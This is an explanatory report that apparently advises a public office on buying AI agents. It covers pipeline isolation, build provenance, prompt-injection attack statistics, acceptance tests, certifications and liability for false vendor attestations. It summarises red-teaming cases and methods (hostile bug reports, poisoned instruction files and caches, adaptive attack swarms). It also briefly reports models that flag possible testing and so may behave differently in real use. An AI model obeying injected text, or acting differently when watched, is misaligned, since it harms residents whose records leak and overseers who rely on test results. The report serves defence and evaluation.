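Jobs that read outside text should have no secrets, and secrets can be in unexpected places. Isbarov and colleagues found that GitHub's standard step for copying a repository to the runner also saved an access token in a settings file that the agent could read. Simulated tests tend to miss this. When the researchers ran the same attacks in AgentDojo, it rated as safe 10 of the 14 that worked in real pipelines, because its imitation tools had no such file. A vendor's AgentDojo score is therefore poor evidence of how safe its agent is in a real pipeline.

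An agent without write access can still pass its output to a separate job that has that access, but outsiders can exploit this handover. In a sample of 13,392 workflows that used AI components, Wang and colleagues confirmed by manual review that outsiders could exploit 496, or about 3.7%. In 419 of those, the flaw was in the handover, where a later script acted on something the model had written. Most of the 496 used a GitHub component that mainly returns a model's answer, so an attacker may not need an agent with powerful tools.

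The job with write access should accept only what the team has defined in advance. If the agent sorts issues, it can return one label from a fixed list. Bug fixes can't be listed in advance, but ordinary code can still reject any patch that changes a workflow, an instruction file or the list of outside components.

| Job | What it reads | Credentials | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | The bug report and the code | None | Propose a patch |
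| Test | The patch | None, because testing runs code that the agent wrote | Report whether the tests pass |
| Submit | A patch that passed the tests and the file checks | A token that can only open pull requests | Open one pull request |
| Release | Merged code, and no shared cache | The publishing credential | Publish once a second person approves |

One person should review the change before it is merged into the main version, and another should approve the release. These approvals protect the website only if no credential can bypass them. Cline told Khan that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval, but the nightly job's credentials could publish to the same places without it.

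Network limits are a useful backstop. If the runner can connect only to approved addresses, a fooled agent cannot download an attacker's program or send a secret to the attacker's server. But the pipeline must connect to GitHub, and in Comment and Control the credentials leaked through GitHub's own comments and logs.

### How GitHub's agent workflows apply these limits

GitHub now offers Agentic Workflows, which has most of these boundaries built in. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't. The agent runs in a container, a sealed-off part of the runner, and has no secrets. It calls its language model through a separate proxy, which adds the key to each request. Another component holds the keys for the agent's tools, and a firewall restricts its internet access.

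The agent can read from GitHub but cannot write to it. Its requests to post a comment or open a pull request go into a buffer. After the agent finishes, ordinary code checks the buffer against the team's settings. It discards any type of action the team has not allowed, caps the number of actions (such as three pull requests per run) and removes secrets and unwanted links. GitHub then carries out only what remains. The firewall, the proxy and the tools each keep their own logs.

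GitHub acknowledges that its design is a compromise, because a coding agent needs compilers and other programs on the runner. The design gives the agent read-only access to the runner's files and hides selected folders. The agent could presumably read a secret in any folder that nobody thought to hide. The checks on the buffer also can't recognise a subtle security flaw in a well-formed pull request, so the team still needs human reviewers.

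GitHub lists Copilot, Claude Code and Codex among the agents that can run this way. If the office's agent cannot, the vendor or the IT team has to build equivalent limits. Switching platforms would not avoid the problem, because Isbarov and colleagues reproduced two of their instruction-file attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face.

### What signed build provenance proves

The office also needs to know that the harness it installs came from the vendor's pipeline. It can check this using build provenance, a signed record of where and how a release was built. The usual format comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework. During the build, the build platform records the repository, the exact version of the source code, the build workflow and a hash of the finished package, then signs the record. Before installing the package, the office's software can check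 the signature and compare the package's hash with the recorded one.

Engineers often call this record an attestation, which can mislead a buyer, because a machine produces it and it is not a promise from the vendor. It also differs from remote attestation, which covers the code currently running.

Provenance often accompanies trusted publishing, in which a registry such as npm accepts a release directly from an approved workflow. Datadog Security Labs points out that the vendor needs no long-lived publishing token with this method, so there is none to steal. Cline had started using it before the February incident. StepSecurity noticed that someone had published the unauthorised release by hand from a user account, whereas every earlier legitimate release had come through the trusted workflow. Endor Labs therefore suggests that users check whether a new version has a provenance record before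 they install it.

But npm had accepted the unauthorised release because the old token still worked. Provenance records therefore protect the office only if its software refuses any version without a valid one. The vendor should also close every other publishing route, as Cline says it has now done.

A provenance record would not have exposed the altered Amazon Q release. The attacker's code was in the genuine repository and the genuine pipeline built it, so an accurate record would have shown nothing wrong. The same would be true of a release that Cline's nightly job built from a poisoned cache. The blog Adventures in Nodeland makes a similar point about the JavaScript package Axios. An attacker took over its maintainer's active login session, so a provenance record would have confirmed that the release came from the right person.

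Provenance also does not show whether an attacker influenced the agent that wrote the code. If a hostile bug report led one of the vendor's coding agents to add a security flaw, and a reviewer missed it, the record would still correctly identify the version containing the flaw. The office should therefore ask who reviewed each change as well as where the release was built.

### Wording for the two pipelines

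Cline gave Khan a mistaken assurance because its staff had relied on a management page that showed no active tokens but did not list the relevant one. Cline now tests whether the old credential still works. Vendors should likewise base statements about an agent's limits on tests of those limits. Testers can run their own commands in the agent's job to see whether they can find a secret, change the code or write to a cache that the release job uses.

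For the office's pipeline, the vendor can describe only the configuration it supplied:

> On 1 March 2027, version 4.2 of the coding agent, configured as in Annex G, started only when a maintainer on the office's list requested it, and worked from the text that the maintainer had approved. Its job had no secrets and no write access to the repository, and shared no cache with any job that could publish. A separate proxy held the key for the model. The agent loaded standing instructions only from the main version of the repository and could connect only to the addresses in Annex G. It could not merge or release code. A separate job opened pull requests from its patches and refused any patch that changed a workflow, an instruction file or the list of outside components. In the attached test, we ran our own commands in place of the agent's, and none got past these limits. The office controls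 the repository's settings and the human reviews, and we have not verified them. A hostile bug report could still lead the agent to propose harmful code. We will issue a new statement before we change any of these limits.

The statement about the vendor's own pipeline has to cover the agents that its engineers use:

> We published version 4.2 on 1 March 2027 through the workflow named in Annex H, the only way to publish this product. We tried every retired publishing credential, and none worked. The release has a signed provenance record that links it to the source code version in Annex H. An employee other than the author reviewed each change since version 4.1, including every change an AI agent wrote, and a second employee approved the release. Annex H lists the AI agents we use on this product's code. None of them could merge a change, obtain a publishing credential or write to anything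 the release workflow reads, except by proposing a change for review. The provenance record does not show that the code is safe, and our reviewers may have missed a harmful change. If we learn of an unauthorised release, we will tell the office within 24 hours. We will issue a new statement with each release.

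## What can testing show about resistance to prompt injection?

Vendors don't have to fool the model to test the limits that ordinary code enforces. But a fooled model can still write a misleading draft, and it can do more harm if the code has a gap. The office therefore also needs to know how often hostile text fools the model, which testers can learn only by attacking it.

Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. To calculate it, they have to decide what counts as an attempt and as a success.

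### One competition, several success rates

In late 2025 Gray Swan, a company that runs contests in attacking AI models, invited the public to try indirect prompt injection on 13 models. The range of 0.5% to 8.5% given earlier comes from this contest. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, worked on it with several developers. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people took part and that at least one attack succeeded against every model.

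*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successful attacks in 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. Participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging, and the success rate was 12.8% when measured against the 67,634 submissions alone. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate per attempt, 0.5%, but participants found a working attack in 13 of its 37 scenarios. A vendor could truthfully say that this model resisted 99.5% of attempts or that it failed in about a third of the scenarios.

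The success rate also depends on what counts as a successful attack. In most scenarios, the agent had to take the harmful action and also hide it in its final response. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate of 8.5%. The higher figure is more relevant to the office, because a leaked record does harm even if the agent reports it.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. A stranger who emails the office would know less. But a more skilled attacker with the same knowledge as the participants could succeed more often.

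### What the vendor has to disclose with the rate

A buyer can't interpret an attack success rate without knowing the model version, the harness, the tools, the attacker's goal, the number of attempts and whether the attacks adapted to the defence.

The vendor should name every model in the product. In the competition, attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of attempts and against the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 1.3%. If the office's agent plans with a large model and reads emails with a cheaper one, a result for the large model doesn't cover the one that reads the hostile text. Cheaper models are improving, and *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports progress in Haiku 5.5. The vendor should also give each model's version or date, because a name alone may not identify it. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026) covers an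 October update to two models that kept their names.

The harness and tools can affect resistance more than the model does. VentureBeat's report on the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, says that none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

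An average success rate can hide how often attacks achieve the most serious goals. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), testers tried to make an agent do five things, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the rates for individual goals differed widely. The office should ask for a separate rate for each goal, because a stolen case file is more serious than a false sentence in a draft.

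The choice of attack can change the result just as much. In *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026), the success rate against one undefended model, Qwen3-235B, ranged from about 3% to 55% across five kinds of attack. A vendor that tested only the weakest kind could truthfully report a success rate of about 3%.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose the vendor attacks the agent 300 times and every attempt fails. The true success rate may still be above zero. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row is

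(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

When *p* is 1%, this comes to about 0.05. A true rate of 1% would therefore produce a perfect score about one time in twenty. Solving for the exact point gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

so the test supports a 95% upper bound of about 1%. A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of attempts. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the vendor would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

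An attacker needs only one success. At 1% per attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts works is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

The table gives the chance of at least one success for other rates and numbers of attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

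A public mailbox can easily receive 1,000 hostile emails in a year, so a rate that sounds negligible may not protect it.

### Why real attempts are not independent

These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results. When CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. With an independent 57% chance each time, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded. Some attacks evidently kept failing, so repeating them added little. For the same reason, the office would learn much less from 300 slightly reworded copies of ten attacks than from 300 different attacks, and the 1% bound would be too optimistic for the copies.

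Real attackers also reuse attacks that work. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had beaten the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. Once an attacker finds an email that works, sending it again may therefore have about an even chance of success, even if only 0.5% of all attacks on that model succeed.

The attacker may not even have to practise on the office. The 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. An attacker could therefore develop an email against a well-defended product elsewhere and send it to the office once, so the office would see no failed attempts beforehand. Attacks that beat a weak model, Qwen3 VL 235B, never worked on Opus 4.5, so a vendor can get a flattering score by testing a strong model with attacks developed against weak ones.

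### Attacks that adapt to the defence

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises after seeing how the defence responds. CAISI showed the difference this makes in its January 2025 tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and its British counterpart then developed new attacks for that model on one set of tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The model is now obsolete, but a vendor that reports only results from existing attacks can still mislead a buyer in the same way.

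*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reports adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's safety rules). The attacks bypassed all 12, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

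Newer models are much harder to attack, but adaptive attacks still work. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues used groups of cooperating AI agents to attack models in 100 simulated scenarios. In the main comparison, three of Google's smaller Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon and broke none of its scenarios within 150 attempts each. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, it broke 13 within 150 attempts and 34 within the full 320. A perfect score against one attacker therefore doesn't show how a model would fare against a better one.

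These figures may not apply directly to the office. The researchers switched off Google's defences outside the model, and their attacker received a score after each attempt, which a stranger sending emails would not. The attacks also tried to trigger unrelated and mostly harmless actions, which a model may be less likely to refuse than theft. On the other hand, the researchers work at Google DeepMind and reported weaknesses in their own company's best model.

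Open-weight models are attractive to defence buyers with closed networks because anyone can download them, but Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each resisted only one scenario in 100. A ministry that installs such a model has even more reason to rely on limits in the harness.

### The figures that developers publish

A bidder will probably quote the model developer's own results. Developers publish these in system cards and research papers, but they measure different things.

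| Model | Published result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 0% in coding, and 78.6% by the 200th attempt on a graphical interface | No added safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Similar to or better than Opus 5 on every reported injection test | No production safeguards |
| Recent Gemini models, October 2026 | Below 1% | Attacks reused from the Gray Swan contests |
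| Gemini 4 Argon, November 2026 | 13% within 150 attempts and 34% within 320 | Adaptive attacks, with defences outside the model switched off |

The second row comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which also warns that the model is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. A buyer should ask which instructions these are and whether the vendor's harness guards against them. Both Gemini rows come from Kurakin and colleagues.

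OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has a section on prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, so a bidder that quotes the September result for an agent running on GPT-6.2 is describing a different model.

The office can't rank these models by their published figures. The share of single attempts that succeed will be lower than the share of scenarios in which at least one of hundreds of attempts succeeds, even for the same model. Reused attacks are easier to resist than attacks adapted to the model. Developers could also prepare for some of the reused attacks, because the organisers of the 2025 contest gave each participating company the successful attacks on its own models. Part of the later improvement on those attacks may come from training against them.

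It makes more sense to compare two versions from the same developer on the same test. Contests that set the same scenarios for several companies' models are fairer than system cards, though participants spread their effort unevenly. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held further rounds up to August 2026 and has since organised a bounty for attacks on production harnesses. Its results should be more useful to the office if it is buying one of those harnesses. No public test includes the office's own tools and permissions.

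### Checking a claim about the architecture

A low attack success rate can't confirm that untrusted content never reaches the planning model. The model may have received the content in all 300 attempts and ignored it. To check an architectural claim like this, someone has to look for a route by which untrusted content could reach the model.

A reviewer starts with the design and lists every source of text for the planning model, including error messages, stored memories and handovers from other agents. The reviewer then reads the code and settings that handle each source. A reviewer can read all the code that builds the model's context, even though nobody can list every possible attack. The office also needs to check, using the build provenance described earlier, that the product it will install contains this code.

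Next, the testers try to move data across the boundary, tracking it with marker words as they would for metadata. They put one phrase in a test email and search for it in the planning model's input, the tool calls and the instructions that agents send each other. They put a different phrase in an invented case file for another resident and check whether it appears in any outgoing message. If either phrase turns up where the vendor said it could not, the vendor's claim is false, even if no harm followed.

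The search can miss a phrase that a model has translated or summarised, but comparing two emails can catch this. Suppose the vendor states that the planning model receives only one category from each email. The testers send two payment questions from the same invented resident, one ordinary and one full of hostile instructions. If the agent puts both in the same category, the planning model's input should be identical in both runs, apart from details such as the time. Any other difference means that the planning model received something besides the category.

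A single unexplained difference disproves the claim. The office needs the code review as well as the tests because a rare type of attachment might be handled by different code, so even a large number of matching pairs can't prove the claim.

### An acceptance test for the office

Before paying for the agent, the office could test the whole product on a copy of its own systems filled with records of invented residents. The vendor would supply the exact model versions, harness, tools and settings it plans to deliver, and agree not to change them during the test. The numbers in the table would be a reasonable start, though no rule sets them.

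| Part | What the testers do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Send 200 harmless emails, including some that look suspicious, such as a resident quoting a scam message | A share of correct results that both sides agreed beforehand |
| Boundaries | Use marked data and paired emails, and send forbidden calls directly to the harness | No crossing, and no forbidden call runs |
| Known attacks | Make 300 varied attempts at each goal | No serious harmful action |
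| Adaptive attacks | Spend ten working days revising attacks in response to what the agent does | No serious harmful action |

The first part prevents the agent from passing by refusing to do anything. For the attacks, the office could choose four goals: sending out another resident's record, changing a bank account, deleting a letter and putting a false statement in a draft. The first three are serious harmful actions. The fourth needs its own limit because isolation doesn't prevent it.

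The testers can start from NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a US government version of the AgentDojo test code. CAISI used it to add attack goals such as bulk data theft and running a malicious program, and the second suits the IT team's agent. The testers would have to replace the simulated tools with the office's own. They should also develop their adaptive attacks on some test cases and score them on others, as CAISI did.

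To judge each attempt, they should inspect the mail system and the case records, not the agent's reply, since a successful attack may leave that reply looking normal. They should record separately whether the model requested the harmful action and whether the harness let it run. The finished result might read:

> Between 8 and 26 February 2027, testers chosen by the office attacked version 4.2 of the correspondence agent, using the models, tools and settings in Annex J. They made 300 varied attempts at each of four goals and then revised their attacks for ten working days. Across both stages, the model generated 19 requests for forbidden actions, and the harness blocked them all. Hostile emails led the agent to include false statements in 31 drafts. Annex J lists every attempt by goal and kind of attack. These results do not show that other attacks would fail.

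This result is more useful than a report of no successes, because it shows that the attacks sometimes worked on the model and that the harness then stopped the action. The 31 false drafts are a reason for the office to have clerks check replies against the case file.

### Testing again after a change

The office should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes a model, the harness, a tool or the standing instructions. A newer model isn't always more resistant. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted both new models after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance". Jailbreaks differ from prompt injection, but a new version could be less resistant to either.

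The office can run boundary tests and known attacks automatically within a day or two, so it can repeat them after every change. It can reserve the ten days of adaptive attacks for a new model or a major change to the harness. The GSA clause's notice period for a new model is long enough to finish those attacks, but the office may get less warning when a provider retires a model. In that case, it could run the automatic tests first and have a clerk approve every outgoing email until the adaptive attacks are finished.

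The vendor may tune its product to a test it has seen, so the testers should keep some attacks secret and add new ones each time. Repeating the test would reveal a large loss of resistance but could miss a small one. If the true success rate of attacks doubled from 0.5% to 1%, the expected number of successes in 300 attempts would rise from 1.5 to 3, a difference that could easily be chance.

### What a pass would leave unproved

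A pass shows that these testers did not complete a serious harmful action with the attacks and time they had. An attacker with more time or a stronger model might succeed. Attackers will also have better models next year, when the office may still be running the version it tested.

The model may also behave differently in real use than in tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's two newest models more often flagged that they might be in a test than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that detects a test might resist attacks that would succeed outside it. Testers can reduce this risk by using realistic names, letters and case histories, but they can't rule it out. The risk doesn't extend to refusals by the harness,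 which don't depend on whether the model detects a test.

The test copy can also differ from the live system. If an administrator gives the live agent's account an extra permission or leaves an old shared folder connected, the agent has access that nobody tested. Before the agent goes live, the office should compare the two sets of permissions line by line and repeat a few harmless boundary tests on the live system, using an invented resident's record.

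## Who stands behind an attestation, and what happens if it is false?

The office can test the agent for a few weeks but may use it for years, and for most of that time it will rely on the vendor's signed statement. How far it can rely on that statement depends on who checked it and what the vendor would lose if it were false.

### Who does the checking

A vendor might attest that the harness sends email only to the address on record for a case. If nobody else has checked this, the vendor's signature shows who made the claim and when, which the office will need in a dispute, but not that the claim is true. Vendors know their products best, but they also want the sale, and their assessments can be badly wrong. LOGZONE, a US Navy supplier, gave its own network security the maximum score of 110 under the NIST standard for defence contractors, according to Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026).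 Government assessors scored it −170, on a scale that goes down to −203.

The seller may instead pass on a statement signed by the integrator that built the harness. This is better evidence if only the integrator can see the code. But the office has no contract with the integrator, so it may have no claim against the integrator if the statement is false. The integrator should address the statement to the office, or the seller should adopt the statement as its own. A main contractor remains responsible for work it gives to another company. In 2025 the defence contractor MORSECORP admitted that for more than four years it had used an outside company to host its email without ensuring that the company met the required security standards (US Department of Justice, *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*).

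An independent auditor can establish that the address check existed and worked during the period examined, but cannot give the same assurance about the model's judgement. The website stateofai.pages.dev quotes the audit firm Linford & Co as advising that auditors can give reasonable assurance on the controls around an AI system, but not on its output. The vendor usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope for more work. The office should therefore ask for the full report, including any exceptions the auditor found.

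A government assessor doesn't depend on the vendor for fees, and LOGZONE's two scores show how much an outside check can matter. But the government assessors in that case examined the company's network, as CMMC assessors do. No US government body appears to routinely certify how a commercial agent handles a hostile email.

### What hardware can prove about the harness

Remote attestation lets the office check which code is running without relying on the vendor's word. The harness runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of the server that the processor isolates even from the operating system, and the server's hardware signs a report containing a hash of the code and settings loaded at launch. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the office can also send a random number for the hardware to include in the report, which prevents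 anyone from passing off an old report as a new one. The office still has to trust the chip maker or cloud company whose key signed the report.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built such a system for agents. It proves that a published safety filter ran before each reply, while keeping the developer's own agent private. They altered the filter's code in ten trials and the reply in 100, and the check detected every change. Running the system in the protected area made replies and filtering about 25% to 38% slower.

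The proof shows only that the filter ran. In a test by Jin and colleagues, one of the filters, Llama Guard 3, caught just 54% of the unsafe content, and the hardware would have produced an equally valid proof when the filter missed the rest. They therefore warn developers not to advertise the result as proof of safety. Their agent's model also ran outside that hardware, on another company's servers. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a separate method, SVIP, for showing which model produced an output. Even if the office knew which model had read a letter, it couldn't predict how that model would respond to the next one.

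Anything loaded after the measurement needs separate protection, so the policy that limits the agent's tool calls should be part of the measured settings. An agent that can run any command, such as the IT team's agent, should not run in the same protected area as the software that checks it, because it might bypass the checks.

Researchers are trying to extend such proofs to cover what an agent does as well as the code it runs. *Attestation is All You Need* (November 2026) proposes AEGIS, a system that attests whether the observed actions of an agent on a supercomputer stayed within limits derived from its authorised job. This is closer to what the office wants to know, though it would still depend on someone setting the right limits.

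### What the common certificates cover

A bidder is more likely to offer a certificate than a hardware proof. The four certificates in the table cover different things, and only AIUC-1 was designed for agents.

| Certificate | What it examines | Who audits and who pays | Prompt injection | Tool permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 (criteria last revised in 2022) | The vendor's controls on security and, if the vendor chooses, on matters such as privacy | An accounting firm that the vendor hires | No specific criterion | General access controls |
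| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | How an organisation manages AI | A certification body that the vendor hires | No specific control | No rule for individual tool calls |
| FedRAMP (20x began in 2025) | The security of a cloud service | Usually an assessor that the provider hires, with government review | No specific test of the agent | Access to accounts and systems |
| AIUC-1 (January 2026 version) | One AI agent or product | An auditor that the vendor chooses, while AIUC runs the attack tests | Covered | Covered |

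A SOC 2 report comes in two types. Type 1 describes controls on a single date, and Type 2 also tests whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. The vendor writes the system description that the auditor examines, so the office should check that the description includes the agent. The vendor can also add its own control, such as "code outside the model checks every tool call", and have the auditor test it. That would make the report far more useful to the office than one based on the general criteria alone. KPMG expects forthcoming changes to the criteria to cover newer technologies, including AI.

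ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, with controls on matters such as policies, impact assessments, data and suppliers. A well-run company could earn the certificate and still sell an agent with no approval step. According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), ISO 42001 concerns how an organisation governs AI, while AIUC-1 concerns a particular deployment. Schellman is an audit firm that sells both kinds of audit.

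FedRAMP's traditional route applies controls from NIST SP 800-53 to a cloud service. The newer 20x route relies more on automated evidence, measured against a shorter set of "key security indicators" covering areas such as identity, logging and change management. This evidence can be more up to date than a yearly report. It helps buyers check the cloud host, but an agent running on a secure host can still send a resident's record to a stranger.

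AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls under six risks in the January 2026 version, including filtering input and preventing unauthorised actions by agents. The auditor Sensiba says that auditors must review production code, settings and logs, and that each agent must be tested with thousands of hostile prompts before it is certified. AIUC-1 is the only one of the four certificates whose standard process includes attacking the agent. But a vendor can satisfy an input control with a filter, without providing input isolation. The standard also changes every quarter, so the January controls may already be out of date.

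Schellman says AIUC helps a company find and fix gaps, then runs the technical tests before the auditor carries out the audit. AIUC also writes the standard, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. It therefore has a commercial reason to let customers pass, although an insurer that certifies bad agents will eventually have to pay claims on them. The office should ask for the attack results and the list of tools the testers connected.

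Since June, Cloud Security Alliance (2026) has included AIUC-1 certificates in its public registry, where the office can look up a bidder. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, for a sales coaching product, describes the certificate as covering a specific AI system or product. The office would therefore learn little about a vendor's correspondence agent from a certificate for its customer service agent. In November, Schellman (2026) announced a single examination of cyber and AI risks, developed with AIUC and the American accountants' body that sets the SOC 2 criteria.

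### When a false statement becomes a false claim

In the United States, a false attestation can cost a vendor much more than the contract. The False Claims Act lets the federal government recover up to three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim, from a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment. The claim is usually an invoice, and a false attestation can make that invoice false.

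Suppose the vendor signs the earlier statement that no tool call runs when the policy check is unavailable. In May it changes the harness to let calls run during these outages, so that replies don't pile up. It doesn't tell the buyer and keeps sending invoices. Three questions would determine whether it has broken the Act.

- Is the claim false? An invoice can be false because of what it states, or because it leaves out a breach that makes it misleading. If the contract requires the limit to stay in place, the invoices from May onwards could be false.
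- Is the falsehood material? It must be capable of influencing the decision to pay. The Supreme Court called this standard "demanding" in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), and held that describing a requirement as a condition of payment does not settle the matter. If the government keeps paying although it knows about the breach, that is strong evidence that the breach was not material.
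- Did the vendor know? The Act covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, but not an honest mistake. A product manager who approved the change in May would find it hard to claim a mistake.

The office can influence whether a false attestation is considered material. Now that OMB no longer requires agencies to collect the common security form, the contract should explain why the attestation matters to the purchase. If the office discovers a breach, it should object in writing at once, because continuing to pay without protest would weaken a later case.

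Mayer Brown (2026) warns contractors that a low government score can become documentary evidence that their claims were knowingly false. This gives vendors a reason to avoid tests, but refusing to test can amount to deliberate ignorance, so it is safer to run the tests and disclose the failures.

### What defence contractors have paid

LOGZONE agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144 to resolve False Claims Act allegations over two Navy contracts. Arnold & Porter calculates that this was twice the restitution of $253,572. The firm notes that the settlement does not mention a whistleblower, and suggests that the gap between the two scores probably prompted the investigation. The US Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act* states that the claims were allegations only, with no finding of liability.

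MORSECORP's March 2025 settlement was larger, at $4.6 million, and the company admitted the facts. It had reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told it that the true score was −142, but it did not correct the official record until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The whistleblower received $851,000. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) identifies this as the first such settlement based on a defence contractor's failure to reassess and promptly update its score. An agent vendor that learns of a bypass in its approval step has the same reason to correct its statement immediately.

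These cases can be slow. A whistleblower sued Honeywell in March 2022, and Honeywell Aerospace settled in August 2026 for about $2.04 million without admitting liability. Under the US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), the government gave up its breach-of-contract claims over the same conduct but kept the right to bar the company from future contracts and to sue over defective products. The benefits office can't wait four years for a leaking agent to be fixed, so it needs its own remedies.

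All three cases concerned the contractor's own network. A closer precedent for an agent is the case of a genomics company that sold federal agencies sequencing systems with software vulnerabilities. ComplexDiscovery's *The DOJ’s Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples* counts that settlement among nine cybersecurity settlements in fiscal 2025, worth more than $52 million in total. SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny* adds that a company can be liable even without an attack or data breach.

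Selling the business may not end liability either. Nightwing, which bought the business involved, joined Raytheon in an $8.4 million settlement over Raytheon's alleged conduct, according to the US Department of Justice's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*. Cooperation can help. The department gave the contractor Aero Turbine and its investor credit for it in a $1.75 million settlement.

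The Act protects federal money. Many US states have similar laws, but a British council or an Australian ministry would rely mainly on its contract and the general law on misleading statements.

### Promises that are too vague or too absolute

"We use industry-leading protection against prompt injection" is almost impossible to enforce, because a leak would not disprove it. If an attachment makes the agent send out a case record, the vendor can point to its filter and say that the rest of the industry uses a similar one.

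The attestation "Our agent cannot be manipulated by prompt injection" has the opposite fault. A single email that manipulated the agent would disprove it, and since OpenAI and the NCSC have said publicly that the problem may never be fully solved, the vendor would struggle to argue that it had no reason to doubt it. Even so, the promise may give buyers a weaker claim than it appears to, because a vendor willing to sign it may be relying on exclusions elsewhere in the contract, and could argue that an informed buyer never believed it.

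The claim about the address on record has neither problem, because one entry in the mail system's log can disprove it and the vendor can use ordinary code to make it true.

### Terms that keep a statement true

A signed statement describes the product on one date, so the contract has to require the vendor to keep the statement accurate. Terms like these could do that. The time periods are suggestions.

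| Term | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Version and configuration | The vendor supplies only the versions and settings listed in the annexes, each identified by a hash where possible. |
| Renewal | The vendor signs a new statement before it changes a model, tool, policy or standing instruction, and at least every six months. |
| Evidence | Within ten working days of a request, the office or its auditor may inspect the code, settings, test results and logs behind any statement. |
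| Incident notice | The vendor reports any breach of a stated limit within 24 hours of discovery, whether or not it caused harm. |
| Suspension | The office may switch off the agent or any of its tools at once, and pays no fees while the vendor corrects a breach. |
| Remedy | If a statement is false, the vendor corrects the fault, pays for new tests and the cost of informing residents, and refunds fees from the date the statement became false. The office may end the contract. |

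The renewal term goes further than the GSA clause, which allows notice of a weakened guardrail to come after the change. The office could also require the vendor to confirm on each monthly invoice that the current statement is still true. Someone at the vendor would then have to check every month, and a false confirmation would be easier to connect to a payment.

The vendor should keep the evidence for longer than ordinary logs. The government generally has at least six years to bring a case under the False Claims Act, and Honeywell's settlement covered conduct dating back to April 2020. Settings and test results are safe to keep that long if the testers used invented residents. The full logs contain real letters and case files, so the office should keep only extracts that relate to a suspected breach.

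### Answering vendors' objections

Vendors often refuse to show their code because it contains trade secrets. An auditor can inspect it on the vendor's premises under a confidentiality agreement, but the office then has to know that it receives the same code the auditor inspected. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a hardware proof means little unless the person checking it knows what the code does, and suggests tying the code's hash to an audit. The auditor records the hash of the version it examined, and the office compares it with the hash in the hardware report without seeing the code.

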